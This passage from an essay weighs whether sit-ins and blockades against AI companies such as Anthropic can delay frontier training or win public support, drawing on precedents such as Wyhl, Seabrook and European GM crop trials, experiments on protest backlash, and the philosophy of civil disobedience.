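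Obstructing the leading company would also slow competitors that depend on its results. A competitor that learns from the leader what works can reproduce the result for a fraction of the original cost, as Epoch AI points out. It can't learn from a model that doesn't exist yet. This matters most for the Chinese companies. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, thinks they have begun to fall behind because American companies have made it harder to train on their models' output (distillation). If he is right, stopping the American companies would delay the Chinese ones too, and would gain more time than the present gap between them. Dependence is probably weaker among the American companies, which have overtaken each other too often for one of them to be relying on another's results.

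A delay can also hand the lead to somebody worse. Dearnaley illustrates this from Anthropic's point of view, supposing that things have about an 80% chance of going right if Anthropic gets there first and only 60% if a rival does. On those numbers, a 90-day blockade of Anthropic would gain 30 days but lower the chance of things going right by 20 percentage points. Stop AI would reject the numbers, and the order of arrival doesn't matter to someone who thinks every company's chances are equally bad. But a group that blockades the most careful company because its staff are the most sympathetic, or its entrance the easiest to block, should first consider whether a rival would do worse.

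Anthropic takes the substitution argument seriously. It warned investors in its listing documents that pauses in training could leave it behind competitors, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build it first. He wants legislation that would slow every frontier company at once.

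### Delays that companies chose

Companies have delayed their own work for far longer than any protester has. Anthropic put off pretraining its next model, the main stage of a run, by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and the model's alignment. OpenAI paused some training earlier in 2026 after the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic also held back its Mythos model from February to June, and Tech Trenches quotes Amodei as saying that the company probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result. The substitution argument predicts such a loss when one company waits and the others don't.

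Even these delays may be smaller than they look. One reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished one round of pretraining and would use the chips for later stages of training in the meantime. Tech Trenches complains that nobody outside the company saw the original November date, and notes that Anthropic's products kept shipping on schedule. It still believes that Anthropic moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

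Blockaders would face the same difficulty in judging their own work. If a run began in January, they couldn't tell whether they had delayed it from December, and the company would have every reason to say they hadn't. They could campaign for years, and some could go to jail for it, without learning whether they had prevented anything.

Earlier movements could at least see whether the concrete was being poured.

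### Wyhl

In the early 1970s, the state of Baden-Württemberg in West Germany backed a plan for a nuclear power station at Wyhl, a village of about 3,000 people near the French border. At 5,200 megawatts, it would have been the largest in the world, according to German History in Documents and Images' *Environmentalists Protest the Construction of a Nuclear Power Plant in Wyhl (1975)*. Opponents began with lawful means. They collected nearly 100,000 signatures, and five municipalities and about a dozen individuals went to court, but the builders came anyway, according to the anarchist journal *Interrogations* (1978).

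On 18 February 1975, some 300 local people, mostly middle-aged farmers and winegrowers, walked on to the building site, and within an hour every machine had stopped. Stephen Milder describes the occupation in *The New Watch on the Rhine* (Environment & Society Portal, 2013). Police cleared the site two days later, but tens of thousands of people took it back that weekend, and protesters held it for most of the year.

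The authorities then gave way in steps. They suspended the partial building licence in March 1975, and early in 1976 the state government guaranteed that work would not restart before a final court decision, according to the Global Nonviolent Action Database. In March 1977 an administrative court banned construction because of flaws in the design. Higher courts later overturned the ban, and in 1985 the federal administrative court upheld the licence. By then the plant had lost its political support. Electricity demand had grown more slowly than forecast, and the state's premier, Lothar Späth, had said in 1983 that nobody needed the plant for the time being. The plant was never built, and the site became a nature reserve.

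The occupation stopped work for about a year, and the court's ban stopped it for the next five. After that, weak demand and politicians' reluctance to go through it all again ended the project. The occupiers deserve more credit than that one year suggests, because they acted before much had been built. Without them, the judges in 1977 would have been ruling on a half-finished power station, and Späth might have found it too expensive to abandon.

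The Wyhl occupation was also hard to copy. Opponents along the Upper Rhine had been protesting for four years before it, and had practised with a week-long squat at a reactor site in Switzerland and an occupation of a lead works in Alsace. Visitors to Wyhl who tried to repeat the occupation at Brokdorf and Grohnde in northern Germany met police who had learned from it, and the attempts turned into pitched battles. Both plants opened in the 1980s.

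### Seabrook

The Clamshell Alliance, a coalition of New England anti-nuclear groups, modelled its campaign against two reactors at Seabrook, on the New Hampshire coast, on Wyhl. The campaign led to more arrests than Wyhl but stopped less. Its first occupation, in August 1976, led to 18 arrests and its second to about 180. On 30 April 1977 some 2,000 people marched on to the site, and police arrested more than 1,400 of them, starting the next day. Hundreds refused bail, and the state held them in National Guard armouries for up to two weeks.

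The occupation lasted about a day. Regulators suspended the building permits more than once in the late 1970s over the cooling system, but those suspensions came from a licensing case that lawyers had begun before the occupation.

Financial problems did far more damage to the project. The utility had estimated that two reactors would cost less than $1 billion, but one alone cost more than $6 billion. In 1978, New Hampshire's voters voted out Meldrim Thomson, the governor who had championed the plant, largely because he supported charging customers for it before it produced electricity. The state then banned the charge, and the utility went bankrupt in 1988, by which time the owners had cancelled the second reactor. The first was ready in 1986, the year of the Chernobyl disaster, but the governor of neighbouring Massachusetts refused to take part in evacuation planning, and it did not get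 its full licence until 1990.

Seabrook's opponents therefore won only a partial victory. One reactor was cancelled, mostly because of the project's finances and the voters, but the other still produces power. The mass arrest may have helped turn voters against Thomson by making Seabrook famous across the country, but it may also have hardened his supporters. We can't tell from one election about electricity bills which effect was larger.

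### The crop trials

European campaigners against genetically modified (GM) crops blocked work, but much of what they did was sabotage. From the late 1990s, activists in several countries cut down or uprooted experimental plots. By 2010, Marcel Kuntz of France's national research centre had listed more than 70 attacks on academic or government research in Germany, Britain, France and Switzerland, according to *GM Research Vandalized in Europe* (2010), a summary by ISAAA, which promotes crop biotechnology. Most of the plots were there to test whether the plants were safe.

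From late 1998 until 2004, the European Union approved no new GM crops. This de facto moratorium is the closest precedent for what pause advocates want, because it halted a new technology across a continent while companies were eager to sell it. The attacks on trials overlapped with it, so they look like a possible cause.

Other causes explain the timing better. In 1996 the British government admitted that mad cow disease had probably spread to people, which badly damaged trust in official assurances about food, and the first shipments of GM soya reached Europe that year. Opposition rose from 33% to 51% in Britain between 1996 and 1999, and from 46% to 65% in France. Supermarkets removed GM ingredients from their own products. Green parties joined the French and German governments, and in June 1999 five member states said they would block further approvals. Under EU voting rules, five governments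 were enough to stop every product from every company, whereas destroying a plot delays one trial by a growing season.

The attacks did disrupt research. An article reposted in 2002 by GMWatch, a campaign site critical of the technology, reported that European field research had "virtually ground to a standstill", citing razed plots and strong public opposition among the reasons. That April the EU's research commissioner, Philippe Busquin, condemned the destruction of an authorised trial of oilseed rape in Belgium, the latest of several, according to Times Higher Education's *Destruction of experimental GMO field trials is unacceptable, says Busquin* (2002). But by 2002 the moratorium was more than three years old, and a company that could not sell a crop in Europe had little reason to test it there.

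In an open letter quoted in Umeå University's *Europe’s leading plant scientists call for urgent action to defend research*, European plant scientists later complained that most countries were refusing permits for field experiments on political grounds. They added that reduced competition had strengthened the largest seed companies. These companies kept selling GM seed elsewhere. By 2018, farmers were growing GM crops on about 0.1 million hectares in the EU and on more than 70 million in the United States.

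### What carries over to computation

The Wyhl campaign was easier because the power station was tied to one site. The builders needed that piece of riverbank, a licence for it, and years of visible work there, which a few hundred neighbours could interrupt. A training run needs a large number of chips in a place with enough electricity. If a company loses the use of one cluster, it can move the work to another or rent one, and few people outside the company will know.

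A planned data centre is the closest equivalent in AI to the clearing at Wyhl. It has a fixed location and angry neighbours, some of whom have already voted against such projects. Stopping one could reduce the computing power available in a few years, but it would not slow a training run already under way. The company would look for another site, perhaps in another country.

Moving the project would satisfy many neighbours, which is another way they differ from the pause movement. A farmer who wanted to protect the vineyards around Wyhl had won once the reactor went elsewhere. People who opposed all reactors had won much less, since West Germany went on opening them until 1989. Someone who fears extinction gains nothing if a training run moves to Texas or Shenzhen.

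The crop campaign is a better precedent for AI, because it ended in a decision that bound every company in the market. But that decision covered only part of the world. GM crops flourished in America while Europe refused them, which did Europeans no harm, whereas a superintelligence trained abroad would be as dangerous as one trained at home. That is why Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of AI alignment research, argues for a treaty. If the substitution argument is right, a ban in the United States alone would delay the frontier by about seven months, which is how far Chinese companies lag behind, or longer if they depend heavily on American models.

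At Wyhl, obstruction gave a court more time to decide a case already under way against the plant. No court or regulator is currently considering whether to stop a frontier training run, so a blockade that delayed one by a week would not serve that purpose. Protesters would first have to persuade a government to consider the question, and the relevant evidence for that is how the public reacts to sit-ins that block doorways.

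## Does disruptive protest win or lose support?

In 2021 the climate group Insulate Britain blocked major roads in England to demand better-insulated homes. The public disliked its tactics, and the group said it had not achieved its goals. But researchers at Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest, credit it with greatly raising the profile of home insulation. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab told Transformer that more moderate groups then won changes in policy.

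Attention, agreement and policy change therefore need to be measured separately. Attention means people hear of an issue and think it matters. Agreement means they approve of the protesters or of what the protesters want, and many people approve of one without the other. Policy change means a government or company acts. Insulate Britain would have looked like a failure in a poll on road blocks but a success in a count of news stories.

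Nobody appears to have published a survey or experiment on how people react to disruptive protest against AI companies. The evidence comes from other movements, mostly the climate movement, and researchers disagree about what it shows.

### Where the 3.5% figure comes from

Stop AI aims to draw 3.5% of the population into protest, a target it takes from the work of the Harvard political scientist Erica Chenoweth. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns from 1900 to 2006 that sought to bring down a government, drive out an occupier or win independence for a territory. About 53% of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, against 26% of the violent ones. Chenoweth later noticed that no campaign in the data had failed if at least 3.5% of the population took part at its peak.

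The comparison is little help in judging sit-ins, because it counts both marches and sit-ins as nonviolent. The data may also overstate how well nonviolence works. The encyclopedia article *3.5% rule* summarises Alexei Anisin's argument that Chenoweth and Stephan left out failed nonviolent uprisings and successful violent revolutions, and overlooked the sticks, stones and burning cars in some campaigns they called nonviolent. Chenoweth has since expanded the data and corrected some errors.

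The 3.5% figure has exceptions too, including Bahrain, where the 2011 uprising drew a larger share of the population and failed. Tanner (2021), in *The rule of 3.5% has been broken*, describes hearing Chenoweth say so on a podcast. The news was unwelcome to Tanner's animal rights group, Direct Action Everywhere, whose members knew the figure well.

In a passage quoted by Commons Library, Chenoweth also cautions that mass participation is usually "the tip of the iceberg", with much broader public support underneath. If so, a turnout of 3.5% of the population is mainly a sign that a movement has already won people over, and a group that reached that figure without wider support could not expect the same result.

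A pause also differs from the goals in the data. Mass protest can topple a ruler when soldiers, police and civil servants stop obeying orders, but a pause needs officials to keep enforcing a rule against powerful companies for years. In the United States, 3.5% of the population is about 12 million people. PauseAI's biggest protest, in London in February 2026, drew around 300, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a 2026 LessWrong post by a technology founder. But winning a single policy can take far fewer people. The same post describes a petition in a small Pennsylvania town that collected just over 1,800 signatures and stopped a data centre.

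### What people think of a blockade

Experiments can compare tactics more directly, because researchers randomly assign participants to read about different protests. *The activist's dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports six such experiments, with 3,399 participants in total according to Psyciencia, a Spanish-language psychology site. Participants read about protest movements, including ones for animal rights and against abortion and Donald Trump. The researchers varied how extreme the protesters' actions were, defining extreme actions as those that harmed others or were highly disruptive, such as blocking a highway or vandalising property.

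In all six experiments by Feinberg and colleagues, participants supported a movement less when its actions were extreme. In five of the six, they also became less favourable to its central cause. In the later experiments, the researchers found that people judged the extreme actions immoral, so they felt less emotional connection to the movement, identified with it less and supported it less.

Activists seem to be bad at predicting how disruptive protest affects support. In *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Popular Support for Social Movements*, a 2017 draft of the same research, self-identified political activists were willing to use extreme tactics because they believed they would win popular support.

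Later experiments consistently find that disruptive protest lowers people's opinion of the activists, but their results differ on whether it also lowers support for the cause. The strongest evidence that it does comes from a preregistered experiment on a representative sample of 8,001 people in France. Some participants learned about a peaceful march, and others about activists occupying an office building, blocking public transport or damaging infrastructure. According to *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, the extreme actions lowered support for the group, willingness to join the climate movement, and support for policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies. The more extreme the action, the larger the drop. Because it included an office occupation, this experiment is the closest of them to what Stop AI does.

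Joly, Wagner and Carstens (2025), in *Worth the Risk?*, found a narrower backlash in Germany. In June 2023 they gave 1,698 people one of three versions of a news report about a climate protest near the transport ministry in Berlin. In the first, protesters demonstrated in a park; in the second, they blocked the street beside it; in the third, they blocked the street and bystanders attacked them. The place and cause were the same in each version, which isolated the effect of the blockade. On a scale from 1 to 11, support for the protesters' actions fell from 8.0 for the park protest to 5.9 for the blockade, and to 5.6 when bystanders attacked. Support for their demands did not change significantly in any version.

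The participants were volunteers, two thirds of them men, and were further to the left than Germany as a whole. Many also already had a fixed idea of climate protest. Of those who read about the demonstration in the park, 23% later remembered a blockade that wasn't in the story. One more article may not move people with such fixed ideas, either towards a cause or against it.

A study by Nylund and colleagues, described in Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025), had a similar result to the German one. In it, 178 Australian psychology students and 511 British adults read about either a peaceful rally or activists blockading property and spraying it with paint. Reading about the blockade alienated people from the activists, but the researchers found no loss of support for the wider movement or for climate action.

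These researchers all showed a description of a protest to every participant they wanted to test. Outside the laboratory, most marches go unreported and most people never hear of them. James Ozden, the founder of Social Change Lab, raises this objection (Ozden, in *Feinberg et al., 2020*). He argues that even if a disruptive protest wins over fewer people per view, it may win over more people in total because it gets so many more views.

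If a march persuades two in every 100 people who read about it, and a sit-in persuades only one in 100 but reaches three times as many readers, the sit-in persuades 50% more people. But wider coverage helps only if the effect on each reader is positive. If the sit-in instead puts off one reader in 100, tripling the audience triples the loss. In the French experiment, extreme tactics lowered support compared with people who saw no protest at all, so more coverage would have done more harm.

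*Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects*, by Vandeweerdt and a colleague, is the best attempt to test real coverage, and it points to a small gain. They collected every mainstream British news article about a disruptive environmental protest over two years. They drew 100 at random, with widely read articles more likely to be chosen, and showed each to about 26 people. They compared these 2,573 readers with 649 people who had read none of the articles. The share who named the environment among the country's top problems rose by 13% from 13%. Support for three environmental policies rose by 3% from 47%, while the share who saw themselves as environmentalists fell by 5% from 54%.

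These results are preliminary and describe the effect of a single article, without television or social media. Vandeweerdt and her colleague think the gain in policy support probably outweighs the loss of identity. Of the 12 people in the field they asked, six leaned towards the same view, one leaned towards the opposite, and five thought it too uncertain to judge.

Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues (2026), in *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes*, offer a reason why studies disagree. Researchers who find a backlash have mostly used invented groups in laboratory settings, so they measure people's first reactions to disruption by a group they don't know. Researchers who study real groups in the field more often find neutral or positive effects, perhaps because people get used to the protesters. British newspaper readers, for example, had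 been hearing about Just Stop Oil for more than three years by 2025. Most people have never heard of Stop AI, so the laboratory results are probably the better guide to how they would react to its next sit-in.

Some of that first reaction may fade. Social Change Lab's *How do different protest tactics and messaging strategies affect attitudes towards animals* found that disruptive protests made people less favourable to animal rights in the short term, but it cites other work by the group in which the backlash did not last. A movement that expects superintelligence within a few years can wait for a backlash to fade only if it doesn't provoke a new one every month.

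### The radical flank effect

An unpopular group can still help its allies. The radical flank effect is the effect that a movement's more extreme groups have on support for its moderate ones. It is positive when the radicals make the moderates look reasonable by contrast, and negative when people blame the moderates for what the radicals do. The sociologist Haines, who first studied the effect systematically, found in *Radical Flank Effects* that donations to moderate American civil rights organisations grew as more radical ones appeared.

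Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested how a radical group affects support for a moderate one in two online experiments with 2,772 participants. Willer and Feinberg had also worked on *The activist's dilemma*. Participants read about one activist group and then about a second, moderate one, whose description was the same for everyone. The researchers varied the first group's demands and tactics separately. In the animal rights experiment, for example, the group either held marches and teach-ins, or blocked the offices of meat producers, poured blood over delivery trucks and in some cases advocated violence.

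When the first group used radical tactics, participants supported the moderate group more. Support rose from 5.01 to 5.25 in the animal rights experiment, and from 69.3 to 73.2 on a longer scale in the climate one. Each gain is about a seventh of a standard deviation, a small effect. Participants in the climate experiment were also more willing to sign the moderates' petition or go to one of their events. But support for the radical group fell by 0.95 points in the animal rights experiment, about four times what the moderates gained.

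Radical demands alone made almost no difference. If the same holds for AI, Stop AI's call for a permanent ban does little to make PauseAI's pause sound moderate, and only its chains and sit-ins could do so. Simpson and colleagues caution that their participants read about the two groups within minutes of each other, which makes a contrast more likely than if weeks had passed. They add that the effect could shrink or even reverse if a movement's opponents persuade the public that the two groups are really one.

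The best-known evidence from outside the laboratory concerns Just Stop Oil, whose members climbed gantries over the M25, the motorway around London, in November 2022. Ostarek and colleagues (*Nature Sustainability*, 2024) surveyed 1,415 people before and after the protests. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also became more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group. Overall support for Friends of the Earth rose from 50.4% to 53.7%, according to the Climate Emergency Fund's *CEF Literature Review April 2026*.

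The fund gives money to disruptive climate groups, so it has an interest in the result. It also recently donated to Social Change Lab, as the Lab's *How to mobilize people on AI risk* discloses, and Ozden and Rogers of the Lab were among Ostarek's co-authors. That doesn't make the result wrong, but the study's design leaves room for other explanations. It had no comparison group that missed the protests, so other news that fortnight could have moved opinion. One of the researchers considered another problem in the discussion of *Disruptive climate protests in the UK*, an account of earlier surveys that found no loss of support for climate policies. The people most likely to hear about Just Stop Oil already care about the climate, and may be readier to move in its favour. A critic writing in *Protest movements* thinks before-and-after surveys of this kind are so prone to bias, for instance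 from people giving the answer they think is wanted, that bias might explain the whole effect.

Attempts to replicate the effect have had mixed results. In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues (2024) ran one experiment with 485 people in Britain, about a university campaign over sustainable food, and another with 455 people in the United States, about fracking. A radical flank raised support for the moderates in the British experiment, but in the American one it mainly lowered support for the radicals.

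Neither the French nor the German researchers found any benefit to moderates. The French result is stronger evidence because the study was larger. If the researchers divided their 8,001 participants evenly, each of the five groups had about 1,600 people, enough to detect an effect as large as Simpson's almost every time. Joly and colleagues had fewer than 600 in each group and would have missed an effect that size about one time in three.

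Mayrhofer and colleagues looked for the effect in German news, using a language model to classify 2,376 articles and 225,121 reader comments about Fridays for Future, a moderate climate group, and Last Generation, whose members glued themselves to roads. In the 30 days after heavier coverage of Last Generation, articles became more favourable to Fridays for Future, and so did comments on left-leaning news sites, while comments on right-leaning sites became less favourable. The gains disappeared over longer periods. Commenters are not typical of the public, but the left-right split matters for a movement that wants both parties' votes.

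Friends of the Earth was also a familiar alternative for people annoyed by Just Stop Oil, because it had campaigned in Britain since 1971 and half the population already supported it. PauseAI lacks that familiarity, so someone who first hears about AI protest from a report of a blocked doorway has no moderate group to compare the protesters with unless the report mentions one.

### What a study of AI protest would have to measure

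The closest experiments on AI test messages rather than protest tactics. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports a randomised trial that Social Change Lab ran in March 2026 with 3,467 British adults to see which harms from AI made people most willing to act. Environmental damage ranked highest. On an index that set it at 100, job losses scored 58 and human extinction came last with 14. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action.

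*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach et al., 2025) suggests three reasons why messages about extinction do so badly. People push away thoughts of their own death, they find exponential change hard to imagine, and a story in which everybody dies leaves nobody to rescue. Yet in experiments with 10,800 British and American participants, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that reading about extinction risk made people more worried about catastrophe, without making them less worried about nearer harms. That worry does not seem to lead to action.

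Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends bringing up catastrophe gradually. In focus groups in July and August, the account that most persuaded men and women of both political leanings started with jobs, data centres and harm to children, moved on to the Hugging Face break-in, and only then turned to future disasters. A sit-in that makes the news for an afternoon can convey perhaps one sentence of explanation, and Stop AI's sentence has usually been about extinction.

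To learn how disruptive protest affects support, researchers would have to show people real coverage of a lawful rally, a hunger strike or a sit-in at an AI company, and compare them with a group that read nothing. They would need to check whether readers could say what the protesters wanted, since a demand is easily lost, as it was in the mixed crowd at OpenAI in February 2025. They would also have to measure support separately for the protesters, for PauseAI and for the policy itself, worded as a pause, a treaty or a ban on RSI. Actions such as signing a petition or writing to a representative would be better evidence than opinions, and researchers would need to ask again a few months later.

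Such a study would need about 4,400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of three percentage points in support for a pause, starting from around 50%. With four groups, that is more than twice the size of the French experiment. Researchers would still have to combine the results with figures on how many people each kind of protest reaches, or Ozden's objection would apply again.

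Even a well-run survey of the public would miss two small audiences that matter a great deal, the staff of AI companies and the officials who might regulate them. There seems to be no published study of what either group thinks of the protests.

### The dispute within AI safety

People who favour disruption tend to think the movement's main problem is being ignored. Michaël Trazzi went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind partly because a short PauseAI protest had frustrated him. He told Transformer that pressuring a company means coming every day and "actually being annoying". In *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, Alfour (2026) argues that most ordinary people and policymakers have never heard of extinction risk from AI, yet most AI policy organisations behave as if people had heard the case and needed persuading. He thinks this is why these organisations care so much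 about looking respectable.

The polls partly support him. An October 2025 Gallup poll found that 80% of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant slower development. American federal policy then moved towards fewer rules. When most voters already agree and nothing happens, the problem may be a lack of attention, because politicians can ignore a view that doesn't affect how people vote. But voters who want safety rules may not want a pause, so a group asking for one still has some persuading to do.

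Alfour's own campaign also shows that a group can get attention without breaking the law. He devised the lobbying plan for the campaign group ControlAI, whose three-person team persuaded more than 100 British parliamentarians from different parties to publicly back AI safety measures. The team talked to them bluntly about extinction, and its success is an argument for PauseAI to be equally blunt, which it can do on an authorised march.

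Others in the field make a bargaining argument that doesn't depend on public opinion. A government that faces only polite protesters loses little by ignoring them. If it also faces people who block doors, and expects their numbers to grow, it has a reason to settle with the polite ones first. This is plausible where the disruption is serious, but a sit-in of two and a half hours gives the authorities little reason to settle.

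Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, told Transformer that the movement's strongest assets are its experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and he worries that a badly run popular movement could ruin both. He has also warned that such a movement risks associating serious organisations with "perceived crackpot protesters". *Promoting enmity and bad vibes around AI safety*, a 2026 post from inside the field, adds that activism tends to spread hostility because dramatic stories about enemies attract attention.

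Organisations in the field already act on this fear. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, hired John Sherman to lead its public engagement and parted with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced of him talking about burning down AI laboratories. Sherman said he regretted the words. The association clearly harmed the centre to some extent, although it came from talk of violence and not from a sit-in.

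The risk to relations with company staff is harder to judge and may be the most important, since Jacob Coxon's resignation seems to have done more for the movement than any sit-in. If blockades make sympathetic employees feel besieged, they could prevent resignations that would have helped the movement more than the publicity does. Employees might also find it harder to ignore their doubts with protesters at the door. Nobody has measured either effect, so confident claims either way are mostly guesses.

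The critics' argument that disruption could divide people by party is better supported. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US told Transformer that the movement must avoid "at all costs" the polarisation that climate change suffered in America. Support for a ban on superintelligence still crosses party lines, and the German comments suggest that disruption can push left and right apart. Simpson and colleagues found no such split by party in their American experiments, so the split isn't inevitable.

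When they published their results, Feinberg and his co-authors suggested that a little-known movement might use more extreme tactics at first to get noticed, then become more moderate to keep its support. AI pause groups were little known in 2024, when Stop AI began its blockades. By the autumn of 2026 the news was bringing them plenty of attention without sit-ins, so by this reasoning the time for disruption was already passing.

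PauseAI's refusal to work with Stop AI may also serve both groups better than an alliance would. Simpson and colleagues expect moderates to gain more from a radical flank when they openly distance themselves from it. This benefit depends on the public being able to tell the two groups apart, and coverage of Anthropic's listing day did not make that easy.

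## When is breaking the law in protest morally justified?

Whether a sit-in is morally justified is a separate question from whether it wins public support. The people who blocked Anthropic's entrance in November 2026 live in a country where they can vote, publish and march, so the staff inside could fairly ask why those means weren't enough. Most philosophers who write about civil disobedience accept that citizens of a democracy may sometimes break the law in protest. They disagree about which wrongs are serious enough to justify it, and about whether protesters may coerce people as well as try to persuade them.

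### An appeal to the majority

The most influential account is by the American philosopher John Rawls, in *John Rawls on Civil Disobedience*, an extract from his book *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He defines civil disobedience as a "public, nonviolent, conscientious yet political act contrary to law", usually meant to change a law or government policy. His account is meant for a nearly just society, a democracy that mostly respects its citizens' rights but still commits some serious wrongs. Protesters there accept the constitution, and they break the law to tell the majority that it is violating principles it already holds.

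Protesters need not break the law they object to. Rawls allows them to trespass or ignore traffic rules as a way of presenting their case. Pause advocates can only break the law in this indirect way, because no law requires anyone to train AI models.

Rawls distinguishes civil disobedience from conscientious refusal, in which a person disobeys an order without trying to persuade anyone, as when a pacifist refuses conscription. Employees who refuse to work on a project they think is wrong do something similar, though usually without breaking a law. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) describes an internal revolt at Google over Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI. In June 2018 Google announced that it would not renew the contract.

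Rawls's first condition for justified civil disobedience is that it target a substantial and clear injustice, preferably a violation of basic liberties or a blatant denial of equal opportunity. If a minority cannot vote or own property, everyone can see it without studying the effects of any policy. But people judge economic policy by theory, statistics and "plain hunch", and reasonable people reach opposite conclusions. Rawls would therefore leave most tax laws to ordinary politics, however unfair some citizens think them.

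Protesters must also have made lawful appeals in good faith and failed. Rawls doesn't ask them to exhaust every lawful means, since they can always repeat their appeals. It is enough that the majority has proved "immovable or apathetic", and in extreme cases, such as a ban on a defenceless minority's religion, protesters need not try lawful means first. Whether lobbying for a pause has failed in this sense depends on how legislatures have responded to it.

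Rawls's remaining condition is restraint when many groups have an equal claim to disobey. If they all disobeyed at once, they could damage respect for the law, and the public would stop listening to any of them. He suggests that they agree among themselves how much disobedience there should be. Critics object that groups may have no time to coordinate and that a small protest can work without overwhelming anyone. In 2018 a group founded by the photographer Nan Goldin scattered fake prescription bottles in the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York and lay down as if dead, to protest against the Sackler family's part in the opioid crisis. Protests like this led large museums to remove the Sackler name.

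The condition is still a useful test, because anyone who claims a right to disobey has to grant it to others with an equally good case. Someone who believed a pause would lead to deaths by delaying new medicines could claim the same right to block the door of the agency enforcing the pause. Rawls notes that an injured minority is tempted to believe its claims are as strong as any other's, and thinks it is often wise to presume that different groups' claims are equally strong.

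### Where AI fits badly

The harm that pause advocates fear has not happened and may never happen. Rawls thinks civil disobedience should respond to a wrong that anyone can see, and the argument that AI could cause extinction rests on the kind of "theoretical and speculative beliefs" that made him leave economic policy to the voters. Experts also disagree about this risk far more than they do about climate change. Nearly all climate scientists think greenhouse gas emissions do harm, whereas AI researchers put the chance of extinction anywhere from almost nothing to more than half.

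The closest precedent is the protest against American nuclear missiles in Europe in the 1980s. Those protesters also broke the law over a catastrophe that had not happened, and the governments they opposed said the missiles made it less likely. Amodei's warning that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first is a similar defence. *Democratic Disobedience* (Markovits, 2005) reports that the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who considered the missile protests at the time, worried that disobedience is much harder to justify when protesters think a policy is merely foolish than when they claim it violates someone's basic rights.

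Rawls was also writing about governments, whereas Anthropic makes no laws and breaks none by training a model. Protesters at the company's door could say their real target is the government that permits the training. But then they owe the company's staff an explanation of why the disruption should fall on them, and a government building might be a fairer place for a sit-in.

### Making a community negotiate

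Martin Luther King thought protests could target private businesses. In *Letter from Birmingham Jail* (1963), he answers clergymen who had called his protests in Birmingham, Alabama, "unwise and untimely". He says any nonviolent campaign has four steps: establishing the facts, negotiating, preparing oneself morally, and only then taking direct action.

In Birmingham, local black leaders negotiated partly with shopkeepers, and stopped demonstrating when the shopkeepers promised to take down humiliating racial signs. Most of the signs stayed up, and the few that came down soon returned. The campaigners then held workshops in which they asked each other, "Are you able to accept blows without retaliating?" They twice put off their protests so as not to disturb a mayoral election. They chose Easter, the busiest shopping season after Christmas, because they wanted the merchants to lose money.

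When the clergymen asked why King did not negotiate, he replied that negotiation was the purpose of direct action. It was meant to "create such a crisis and foster such a tension" that a community which had refused to talk would have to face the issue. He thought protesters brought existing tension to the surface, where people could deal with it, rather than creating it.

By these standards, a sit-in at an AI company can be legitimate if the company could grant the demand and has refused to discuss it. Reichstadter's 2025 letter to Amodei went unanswered, which looks like a refusal. A request for a conditional promise to pause fits King's model well, but Stop AI's demand for a permanent worldwide ban fits it badly because no chief executive could grant one. Stop AI might also have benefited from King's workshops on nonviolence, since one of its founders allegedly struck another member.

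King is strict about which laws people may break. He calls a law unjust if a majority imposes it on a minority but not on itself, or if the minority had no vote in making it. Trespass law is not unjust by either test. King also says a just law can be applied unjustly, as when he was arrested for parading without a permit under a rule that the city was using to preserve segregation. A pause advocate could argue that trespass law is likewise wrong when it protects a company that is endangering everyone, but the comparison is weak. Birmingham used its rule to stop black people from protesting at all, while the police at OpenAI in February 2025 invited the protesters to carry on from the pavement.

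The danger itself comes closer to King's idea of an unjust law. People outside the United States have no vote on what American companies may train, and neither do children anywhere, so both groups have a stronger complaint than the adults of San Francisco. But a superintelligence that killed everyone would also kill its makers, so they run the same risk as everybody else, although they expect much larger rewards.

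### Is it unjust to impose a risk?

Pause advocates can reply to Rawls and Dworkin that the injustice is already happening. Someone who points a revolver with one loaded chamber at a sleeping stranger and pulls the trigger has wronged the stranger even if the gun doesn't fire. On this view, companies that gamble with people's lives without asking them are already violating their rights. If so, training a frontier model is more than an unwise policy, and protesters need only show that the risk is serious, not that extinction will happen.

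Lack of consent alone cannot make a risk unjust. Drivers endanger pedestrians, and airlines fly over houses, without asking anyone. If every bystander had a veto, nobody could drive or fly. People accept these risks, or at least have no strong complaint about them, because the risks are small, most people share the benefits, public rules limit the danger, and courts can make careless people pay damages.

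The size of the AI risk is the disputed part. Road accidents kill roughly 40,000 Americans a year in a population of about 340 million, so the average American has a 0.12% chance of dying that way within ten years. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%, which is more than 80 times as high. Even a 1% chance would be about eight times the risk from roads. But someone who thinks the chance is one in 10,000 believes AI is about a twelfth as dangerous to the average American as traffic, and can fairly ask why it calls for a blockade.

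If a training run has a one in 10,000 chance of killing all eight billion people, whether that risk justifies breaking the law depends on whether one weighs each person's complaint separately or adds the deaths together. Each person faces only a small risk and so has little to complain of, but the total amounts to 800,000 deaths on average, and a catastrophe would leave nobody to compensate.

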